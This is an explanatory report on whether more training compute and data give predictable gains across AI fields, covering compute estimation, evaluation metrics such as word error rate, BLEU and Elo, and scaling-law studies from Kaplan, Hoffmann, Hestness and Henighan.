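# Does more training compute and data yield predictable gains across AI fields, and do the fields improve together?

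## Compute, data and the scores that different fields use

Speech recognition, machine translation, image recognition and game playing developed as separate branches of artificial intelligence (AI), each with its own data, tests and specialists. Most of them now rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. This shared technique raises the questions of whether performance in each field improves predictably with more computation and training examples, and whether the fields improve together. Answering them requires defining some terms first, because the fields use the same resources but measure performance in very different ways.

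### Training and its inputs

Training sets the network's parameters. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), compares the output with the right answer, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Then it takes the next example. For a language model, which predicts text piece by piece, an example is a token, meaning a word or a fragment of one.

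The size of a training run has three sides. Model size is the number of parameters. Data is the number of examples, whether tokens, hours of speech or labelled pictures. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). Anyone who knows two of the three can usually work out the third. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, explains why. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which makes four more. So for a language model

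compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token counts again each time the training repeats it. The European Commission (2025), which uses training compute to help decide which models fall under the European Union's AI Act, works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens: 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 75 thousand billion billion operations.

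The rule gives a reasonable rough estimate. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters, states that training on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is within 7% of that figure.

Model size alone is a poor guide to training compute. In a table of recent open models in *UberWeb* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B has little more than half the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B but took more than twice the compute to train, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama-3.2-3B on 9 trillion.

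The factor of 6 also has exceptions, some of which matter when comparing fields. Some language models use only part of the network for each token, and only the active parameters should be counted. Trinity Large, in the same table, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time, so counting all of them would overstate its compute about thirtyfold. Convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition in the 2010s, apply the same small filter across the whole picture, so each parameter is used in many multiplications per image. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists them as an exception to the parameter-based shortcut, and one has to add up their operations layer by layer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, also requires compute to produce those attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*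 (2026) counts 8 or 10 operations per parameter for each generated token, depending on the method, instead of 6.

Developers often publish too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, so outsiders estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and a guess at how much of that speed the run achieved (30–50% is typical for large runs). Epoch AI attaches an error range to each figure in its database, from a factor of 3 either way for the most certain estimates to a factor of about 31 for the most speculative. These errors affect studies that compare fields using historical compute figures, but not experiments in which researchers train all the models themselves.

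### Loss and task scores

Training reduces a number called the loss. In most of the work discussed below, the loss is cross-entropy, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.3, and one gives zero. Researchers average this loss over text that they kept out of training. An image classifier can use the same formula, with categories in place of tokens.

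Users of a dictation program care about a task score, such as the share of words it gets wrong, rather than its cross-entropy loss, and the two may not improve together. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that loss can fall smoothly while a score with a pass mark jumps, and that scores on a multiple-choice test can reach their ceiling while loss still improves. A report that "performance" scales predictably could refer to either measure, so it matters which one was plotted.

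In speech recognition, **word error rate** is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If the speaker said "the cat sat on the mat" and the system wrote "the cat sat on mat", that is one error in six words, or 16.7%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough words.

Even this simple count depends on which differences are ignored and which recordings are used. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) removes punctuation, capitals and fillers such as "um" before counting, and writes "zero" as "0". By 27 March 2026 it had ranked 86 systems, and the best had an average error rate of 5.42% on short English clips. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 scored 7.44% on those clips, 4.81% on five other European languages and 11.2% on long English recordings, so an error rate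 for Whisper means little unless the test is named.

**Translation: BLEU, and human or learned ratings.** A sentence has many good translations, so there is no single right answer to score against. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, a collection of results for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explain that human judgement is the final standard but is expensive and hard to replicate, so the field also uses automatic scores. The most common was BLEU, which measures how much the system's output overlaps with a human reference translation in runs of one to four words, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the system writes "the cat is on the rug". Five of the six single words match, as do four of the five pairs, three of the four triples and two of the three runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of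 those shares, which is 76 here. "On the mat sits a cat" has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

A translation's BLEU score depends on the reference translation it is compared with. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows one translation whose score goes from almost 0 to almost 100 as the reference changes, with the best human reference producing the lowest score. In practice, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces such extremes.

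Human ratings avoid this problem, but the same system can look nearly flawless or plainly faulty depending on who reads its translations and how closely. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes how raters at WMT, the field's annual contest, now mark the errors in a translation and score it from 0 to 100. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared annotations of that kind with those of highly skilled professional translators under a stricter protocol. The professionals caught 90% of the errors in the WMT-style annotations, but those annotations covered only 21% of the errors the professionals found. Learned ratings, such as COMET, come from neural networks trained to imitate human scores. They are inexpensive to run and usually agree with people better than BLEU does.

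An image classifier ranks the possible labels for a picture. Its **top-1 error** is the share of pictures for which its first label is wrong, and its **top-5 error** is the share for which the right label is not among its first five. If the picture shows a husky and the classifier ranks "malamute" first and "husky" second, that is a top-1 error but not a top-5 error. The standard test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

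Games use the Elo rating, which comes from chess. It gives each player a number based on wins and losses, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the expected result. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win. The scale has no maximum and no natural zero, and a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents.

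A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. The score is usually the percentage that the system gets right, so a system that solves 30 out of 40 problems scores 75%. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%.

### Why points do not convert

The size of a one-point improvement depends on the score and sometimes on the starting level. Cutting word error rate from 6% to 5% removes one error in six, while cutting it from 50% to 49% removes one in fifty. A gain of one Elo point between equal players changes the expected result by about 0.14 percentage points. BLEU points can't be converted into a number of misheard words, because the two scores count different things on different material.

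Even within machine translation, points on different scores are hard to compare. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had compared to estimate how large a gap on each automatic score must be to match human judgments of which system is better. Agreement in 80% of cases required a gap of 2.34 points on BLEU but only 0.56 on COMET-22, a version of COMET. BLEU never reached 90% agreement overall. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched human judgment about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. This makes it hard to chart a field's progress with BLEU, because the historical record consists largely of unrelated systems from different teams.

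Analysts who compare fields therefore have to convert the scores to a common measure, such as the share of remaining errors that a new system removes or the number of years a given gain took. Each conversion depends on an assumption about what counts as equal progress, and a different assumption can change which field appears to improve fastest.

### Two tools for reading the evidence

The first is the logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Training compute varies too widely to show clearly on an ordinary axis. A 2017 translation model introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Epoch AI estimates that this model took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and Apertus took nearly a million times as much. If an ordinary axis one metre long ended at Apertus, the 2017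 model would lie about a thousandth of a millimetre from zero. On a logarithmic axis the two are about six tenfold steps apart.

Such a chart is easy to misread. If error falls in a straight line against logarithmic compute, each tenfold increase in compute lowers error by the same amount. If the vertical axis is also logarithmic, a fall from 10% to 5% covers the same height as a fall from 2% to 1%. Many scaling results approximately follow a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

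The other tool is the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 if there is no straight-line relation. Because r does not depend on units, it can be computed between word error rates and Elo ratings without converting either. This makes r convenient for comparing fields, but it can also mislead.

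Suppose field A gains 1, 3, 1 and 3 points in four successive years, and field B gains 3, 1, 3 and 1. Starting from zero, A's scores are 0, 1, 4, 5 and 8, and B's are 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8. The correlation between the scores is 0.94, even though the correlation between the yearly gains is −1, because each field gained more in the years when the other gained less. The values of almost any two steadily rising quantities will correlate, so a high correlation between them is weak evidence that they are connected.

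Researchers also compute r across models instead of years, to find out whether systems that do well on one test also do well on another. That correlation could be high even in a year when no field advanced.

### Two independent questions

This report covers two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether, within a single field, developers can calculate beforehand how much the error will fall if they multiply the compute or the data by a known factor. The second is whether gains in different fields coincide.

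Suppose speech recognition and translation both halve their errors with every hundredfold increase in compute, but speech developers make that increase between 2012 and 2014 and translation developers make it between 2016 and 2018. Error in each field is perfectly predictable from compute, yet the two fields improve in different years, because the curve relates error to compute and can't be used to predict when anyone will pay for more of it.

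Suppose compute stayed fixed everywhere, but every few years a better training method cut errors by a fifth in all fields. The fields would improve at exactly the same time, but nobody could have predicted the gains from a chart of error against compute. A rush of new researchers or funding into AI as a whole might have a similar effect. Even if fields both scale predictably and improve together, it takes a separate argument to show that scale causes the shared improvement, because better methods often arrive in the same years as bigger training runs.

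## What makes a gain predictable

Researchers who predict the gain from more compute or data usually assume that one part of a system's error shrinks by a constant factor each time they multiply the input, while the rest stays however much they add. As a formula, this is a power law with a floor:

L(x) = floor + a·x^(−b)

The input x might be hours of speech, labelled pictures or training compute, and L(x) is the error or loss of a system trained with that amount. The floor is the error that no amount of x removes. It is above zero in most fields because some recordings are too noisy for anyone to transcribe and nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The rest is reducible error, which equals a when x is 1, and the exponent b sets how steeply it falls as x grows.

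Suppose the floor is 2%, a is 10% and b is 0.3, with x counted in multiples of the starting dataset. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.3), or about one half, so it falls from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.3%. Now suppose a forecaster who ignores the floor has only the first two results and draws a straight line through them on logarithmic axes.

| Data | Actual error | Straight line through the first two results |
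|---|---|---|
| 1× | 12% | 12% |
| 10× | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 100× | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 1,000× | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 10,000× | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The line matches both known results exactly, but then falls further and further below the true error, eventually passing below the floor, the lowest error any system can reach. Its exponent is also wrong (0.23 instead of 0.3) because the line is fitted as if all of the error shrinks, when part of it stays fixed.

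A third result might not reveal the mistake. The best straight line through the first three errors accounts for 99.7% of their variation on those axes (R² = 0.997), but it still predicts errors of 2.7% for 1,000 times the data and 1.7% for 10,000 times.

When someone reports that error "scales predictably", they may mean only that a smooth curve passes close to the results of finished runs. They may also mean that the curve predicts the error of a larger run before anyone trains it, or that it stays correct after developers change the training method or data. As the example shows, a curve can fit finished runs well and still forecast poorly. Even an accurate forecast doesn't establish that the curve will hold after a change of method, since the larger run usually uses the same method and data as the small ones.

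### Splitting compute between model size and data

A fixed amount of compute can train a large language model on little text or a smaller one on more, so developers have to balance model size against data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other inputs were not in short supply. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. In their formulas the loss keeps falling toward zero, although they noted that it must flatten out before it gets there.

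Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's, and put both inputs and a floor into one formula:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having trained on only D tokens. Adding data shrinks B/D^β but not A/N^α, so a developer who increases only one input soon gains very little.

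Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups agreed that loss falls as a power law, but they disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group recommended a model about 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's group recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

The equal split follows from the formula if the exponents α and β are close. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with compute fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer reduces it, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. If α and β are nearly equal, N and D have to grow at nearly the same rate to keep the two sides equal.

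Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the rate on the same schedule for all their models, and used measurements from partway through training as the results for shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was worse than if the run had been planned to end there. That made training on less data look less effective than it was and, by Hoffmann's account, led the fit to favour larger models. Kaplan's models were also smaller, and the best model size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows.

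The schedule explains only part of the difference. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes a study in which Porian and colleagues reproduced both answers by changing a handful of settings. One setting was whether the parameter count included the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out changes the slope.

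Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their forecast with a large run. Their experiments at fixed budgets went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, had taken 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train, nearly 200 times as much. They calculated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained a model with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied text.

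This was a real forecast, made well beyond the fitted runs, but only of which model would perform better, not of an exact loss. The comparison was also somewhat imperfect, because Chinchilla used a better training algorithm than Gopher and its larger training set was more likely to include text from the tests. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale and none at intermediate scales.

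### An error in the constants

Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of Hoffmann's runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula again and got different constants:

| | E (floor) | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
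| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors later confirmed. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published text added to the error. The published range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also far too narrow. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

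Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice still holds. Their original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the ratio used to train Chinchilla and with the results of their two other methods. The corrected constants give about 20, which matches all three.

The case also shows that two fits can predict nearly the same loss near the data but differ much more on how much improvement remains. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones 1.97, which is less than 3% apart. But the original constants put that loss 0.23 above the floor and the corrected ones only 0.16, so the original constants leave almost 50% more room for improvement.

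A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in compute. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. By the same formula, a model with well-balanced size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. A developer can therefore forecast loss to within a few percent and still waste much of the compute budget.

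The floor also makes exponents from different papers hard to compare. Kaplan's exponent for model size, 0.076, describes how the whole loss falls, while the corrected α, 0.348, describes only the reducible part. With unlimited data, the whole loss in the corrected formula falls with an average exponent of about 0.11 between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, which is much closer to Kaplan's figure.

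*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use therefore often train a small model for much longer. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter, so a forecast for such a model has to hold at about a thousand times the ratio that the compute-optimal experiments were designed to find.

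### Judging a formula by its forecasts

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that researchers should judge a scaling law by its error on results left out of the fit. They tested several formulas on learning curves for 72 image tasks, 5 translation models, 5 language models and 10 other language tests, fitting each formula to the lower half of a curve's range and comparing its forecasts with the upper half.

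For one image classifier, exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, each paired with its own error floor, gave nearly identical curves over the results used for fitting. An exponent of 0.24 fit those results best, but 0.40 gave the best forecast. Ten times the data removes 42% of the reducible error with an exponent of 0.24 and 60% with 0.40, so reporting the best-fitting exponent would have understated the value of more data.

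In translation, the researchers fitted formulas to the loss of models trained on up to 256 million sentence pairs, then forecast the loss at 512 million. A plain power law was off by roughly 17–26%, and adding a floor on the loss reduced the error to 1–6%. In language modelling, a floor cut the typical error from about 2% to 0.2% or less. Another formula, which also accounted for how well a system does by random guessing, gave the best forecasts on more than 70% of the image tasks and for most of the translation models.

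This is good evidence that error is predictable over short extrapolations in all three fields. Most of the forecasts extended only twice as far as the fitted data, but a developer planning a large run may need to forecast ten or a hundred times further.

Forecast errors grow with distance from the fitted range, even when a formula fits very well. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a rival that combines the model-size and data terms as Kaplan's did. On one collection of training runs, Hoffmann's formula had an R² of 0.995, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. On another collection, with an R² of 0.992, it was more than six times as large. In the first collection, the rival was more accurate than Hoffmann's formula close to the fitted range, but hardly more accurate far from it.

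All these tests are retrospective, because the researchers already had the larger runs and left them out of the fit. This is much better than no test, but it lets researchers choose a formula after seeing which one works. They can't do that if they write down a forecast before the run, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for Chinchilla's size. Many studies neither hold out larger runs nor make a forecast in advance. Li and colleagues examined 51 papers on scaling and concluded that most had not validated their laws in any meaningful way. Only 19 provided their analysis code, and only 13 had trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how far beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate.

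Li and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on choices that papers often leave out. They refitted Hoffmann's formula to three sets of training runs (the 240-odd recovered from Hoffmann's chart, another group's and their own), changing one choice at a time:

- **Which runs to include.** When they kept only runs with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 for large budgets. When they kept only runs with 22 or more, it recommended more than 22. Removing the largest models also shifted the recommendation considerably.
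- **The learning rate.** Using one rate for all their models, instead of finding the best rate for each, changed the law dramatically.
- **Where the fitting program starts.** On Hoffmann's data, a search that began from the published constants returned almost the same constants. A search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit elsewhere.

The fitted constants depend on where the fitting program starts, which explains how the error in Hoffmann's constants could go unnoticed. Many combinations of floor, exponent and scale fit the same runs almost equally well, so the program can stop at a poor one without any visible sign that anything is wrong. These refits mostly tested the recommended split between model size and data, though, which is harder to estimate than the loss. The loss hardly changes near the best split, so even precise measurements leave the exact optimum uncertain.

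### Curves that bend

A power law with a floor always falls, and on ordinary axes it falls more and more slowly, but some learning curves have a different shape. With very little data, a classifier may do no better than guessing, so its error stays flat at first, then drops quickly, and only later follows a power law. Test error can also rise for a while as a model grows, an effect called double descent. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting curves to noisy points. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to pass through every point, noise included, which happens when it has as many parameters as there are points. The error falls again as more parameters are added.

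Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such cases. On logarithmic axes, and apart from the floor, it consists of several nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

This formula describes a curve with one bend. The constant a is the floor, b sets the scale and c₀ is the exponent before the bend. For the bend, d sets the position, c the change in slope and f the width. Each further bend multiplies the second term by another bracket of the same kind and adds three more constants, so a curve with three bends has twelve constants. Without any bends, the formula is the ordinary power law with a floor.

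Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is no evidence in its favour. They therefore tested it on larger runs left out of the fit, using Alabdulmohsin's image tasks among others. It gave the best forecast on 69% of the image tasks, against 4% for the ordinary power law with a floor, and on 75% of the language tasks, against 5%. Its advantage was sometimes large. For one network learning to recognise bird species from ten examples of each, the ordinary power law missed by about 9%, the formula with a guessing level by 3%, and Caballero's formula by 1.8%.

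So a flexible formula can forecast well, but only if the fitted runs already contain some sign of the bend, as they did in most of Caballero's tests. Suppose that in the worked example, a sharp bend at 1,000 times the starting data stops the reducible error from falling any further. With f set at 0.2, the bent and unbent curves at 100 times the data differ by less than a millionth of the reducible error. That is far too little for any experiment to detect, so no fitting method can find the bend in the first three results. At 10,000 times the data, the bent curve gives an error of 3.3% and the unbent curve 2.6%.

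This is a reason to give forecasts as ranges. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) similarly argues that a single curve leaves the outcome inherently uncertain, even when it comes from one of the flexible formulas, which forecast reasonably well. But a range allows only for the kinds of bend its designers thought to include.

### When the method or the data change

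Some patterns carry over to new data. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training set. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on text similar to the training set. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiments on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

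The constants are much less stable. Kaplan's constants depend on the vocabulary and on how text is divided into tokens, so a model's loss per token can change even when its ability doesn't. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues on the DeepSeek language models, in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. That would change the recommended split between parameters and data even if the form of the equation stayed the same.

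Running out of new text is a more serious change. In all of Hoffmann's runs, the models saw each piece of text at most once, so D counted fresh tokens. A developer who repeats data increases D without adding as much new information, and Li and colleagues report that loss then follows a different pattern. Developers can't use the original constants to calculate how much a second or tenth pass would lower the loss, so they have to train a new series of models on repeated data.

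## How fast error falls in different fields

Exponents from separate papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own measure, range of data and treatment of the floor. Two groups partly avoided this problem by running one method across several fields. A group at the Chinese company Baidu varied the amount of data, and one at OpenAI varied the compute.

### More data in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they took a leading network of the time and a large training set, shuffled the set, and split it into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset they trained the network at many sizes and kept the version that did best on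 a fixed set of held-out examples. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics processor time.

The search over sizes matters because a network of fixed size stops improving with more data once it runs out of capacity. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Choosing the best size for each shard removes most of that limit, but it also changes the exponent. Two translation networks of fixed size gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, each with a floor below which error did not fall, while the curve through the best network for each shard had an exponent of about 0.128. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers held fixed.

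Hestness and colleagues divided a typical curve into three regions. In the first, the network has very little data and does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, the error stayed near 99.9%, the rate for guessing at random among 1,000 categories, up to about 25 pictures per category. The second is the power-law region. In the third, the curve flattens at the floor, which mislabeled data can raise. The researchers reached the third region only in toy problems, so the exponents below come from power laws without a floor.

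| Field | Measure | Exponent | Fall with 10× the data | Data needed to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | 0.299 | 50% | 10× |
| Image classification | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% | 9× |
| Image classification | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% | 4× |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.350 | 55% | 7× |
| Translation, German to English | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 26% | 225× |
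| Language, character by character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600× |
| Language, word by word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000× |

The last column is calculated from the exponent. If error follows a power law with exponent b, it halves when the data grows by a factor of 2^(1/b). For speech, that factor is 2^(1/0.299), or about 10. When the exponent is small, a slight change in it changes the factor a lot. The 39,000 for words uses the unrounded exponent, 0.0656. The 0.070 that Hestness and colleagues list for a second network design would give 20,000.

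A tenfold increase is well within the range of data tested, so the figures for speech and images describe observed results. For words, halving the loss would take 39,000 times as much data, a factor about a hundred times larger than the 400-fold range between the smallest and largest shards. Starting from the largest shard, roughly 0.4 billion words, that would mean some 16 trillion words, assuming the loss didn't reach a floor first.

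### Why the comparison is loose

The figures in the table depend on how error is measured, so they don't show that language is thousands of times harder to learn than speech. The three rows for images come from the same networks and the same pictures and differ only in how mistakes are counted, yet ten times the data cuts one measure by half and another by two thirds.

Language is even harder to compare with other fields, because its measure, loss, is based on the logarithm of a probability. A word-level model with a loss of 4.0 gives the right word a typical probability of 1.8%. Ten times the data lowers the loss by 14%, to 3.44, which raises the typical probability by three quarters, to 3.2%. There is no definite answer to whether this is slower progress than cutting a character error rate from 10% to 5%.

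The missing floor probably matters even more, as it did for Kaplan's exponents. With the corrected constants for Hoffmann's formula, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes about seven times the data. Hestness's figure is much higher, at 39,000 times, mainly because it is for halving the whole loss, though the networks and text also differ. Adding a floor would also raise the exponents for speech and images, but by less if the floor is a small part of their error.

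The experiment may not fully support the word "predictable" in the paper's title. With the largest shards, some networks did worse than the power law implied. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor settings and searched for better ones, which closed much of the gap. The improved results are real, but a search prompted by a departure from the power law tends to favour results that fit it. For images, the power-law region ran only from about 25 to 800 pictures per category, a factor of 32. The fits are good over a moderate range and show that error follows a similar kind of curve in all four fields, but they are not forecasts of future training runs.

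Even so, most of the networks learned considerably more slowly than classical theory suggested. By that theory, error should fall with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Estimating the bias of a coin gives 0.5, for instance, since four times as many flips halve the typical error. The theory also didn't explain why the exponents differed between fields.

### Better methods shifted the curves

Within a field, changing the network or the optimizer moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. In speech recognition, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had an exponent of 0.299, and a quite different design, based on attention, had 0.296. In character-level language modelling, two optimizers, the procedures for adjusting the parameters after each step, gave exponents of 0.094 and 0.095, although the loss with one was about 5% lower throughout.

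If the lines are parallel, a better method lowers error as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor would. The factor depends on the exponent. Lowering loss by 5% takes about 1.7 times the data in character-level modelling, while lowering error by 5% in speech recognition takes only about 1.2 times. In a field with a shallow curve, more data therefore helps little, and a small improvement in method has the same effect as a large increase in data.

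### One network design, many kinds of data

Three years later, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, removed two of the differences that complicate comparisons within the Baidu table. They used one network design, the transformer, and one measure, cross-entropy. Every model predicted the next token. Depending on the data, a token might be the level of one colour in one pixel, a code for part of a compressed image, a word fragment or a character in the answer to a mathematics problem.

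The data included about 100 million web images shrunk to various sizes, 100 hours of video, captioned pictures, and computer-generated problems in subjects such as algebra and calculus. For language, the researchers used existing results from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For each compute budget, they plotted the lowest loss reached by a model of any size. They then fitted a power law that levels off at a minimum loss to the results for everything except language.

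| Data | Floor (loss per token) | Exponent in compute | Compute to halve the reducible loss | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38× | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76× | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000× | 0.65 |
| Images, 64×64 pixels, compressed to 256 codes | 4.09 | 0.11 | 550× | 0.64 |
| Images, 64×64 pixels, compressed to 1,024 codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | 320× | 0.70 |
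| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 140× | 0.71 |
| Captions followed by pictures | 1.93 | 0.15 | 100× | 0.70 |
| Pictures followed by captions | 1.97 | 0.16 | 76× | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59× | 0.69 |
| Language | None found | 0.048 | 1.9 million× (whole loss) | 0.73 |

Again, language has by far the smallest exponent and is the only row without a floor. Even with GPT-3's results, Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate how low the loss on text could go, so we can't tell from that row whether language really improves more slowly than images or video.

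The first three rows describe the same photographs at different sizes, and the exponent drops from 0.19 to 0.10 as the resolution increases. Images therefore have no single exponent. It depends on the dataset and the form the data takes, so a developer who changes the resolution has to measure it again.

The floors also need careful interpretation. For 8×8 images, the compute experiments and separate data experiments gave similar floors of 602 and 599 per image. For mathematics, however, the compute fit gave 0.14 but the model-size fit gave 0.28. A model can still have useful things to learn when its loss is near the floor. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their 32×32 image models to classify ImageNet pictures, classification error kept falling with model size even after the loss at predicting pixels had nearly levelled off.

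The last column surprised Henighan's group most. For every kind of data, the best model size grew as compute to a power of about 0.7, so ten times the compute called for a model four to six times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated that exponent at about 0.5 for language. The other kinds of data may need a similar correction, because Henighan's group also took its results from points along longer training runs.

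Henighan and colleagues pointed out that their own laws could not all hold forever. The rule for the best model size implies how much data each compute budget will use, and the learning curve for data gives the lowest loss possible with that amount. The loss predicted by the compute curve falls faster than this limit, so it would eventually drop below it if both trends continued. One of the trends must stop holding at or before that point. The crossing point is extremely sensitive to the exponent for model size, so it is hard to predict when this will happen.

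### Why exponents might differ

One explanation is the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways examples can vary. Suppose a network makes predictions for a new case from the nearest training examples. Halving the gaps between examples takes twice as many examples if they lie along a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If error shrinks in proportion to the gaps, the exponent is 1/d, so error falls more slowly when the data has more dimensions.

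Henighan's pixel images fit this idea, since sharper images have more ways to vary and a smaller exponent. The compressed images fit it less well, because the version with 1,024 codes retains more detail than the one with 256 but has a slightly larger exponent.

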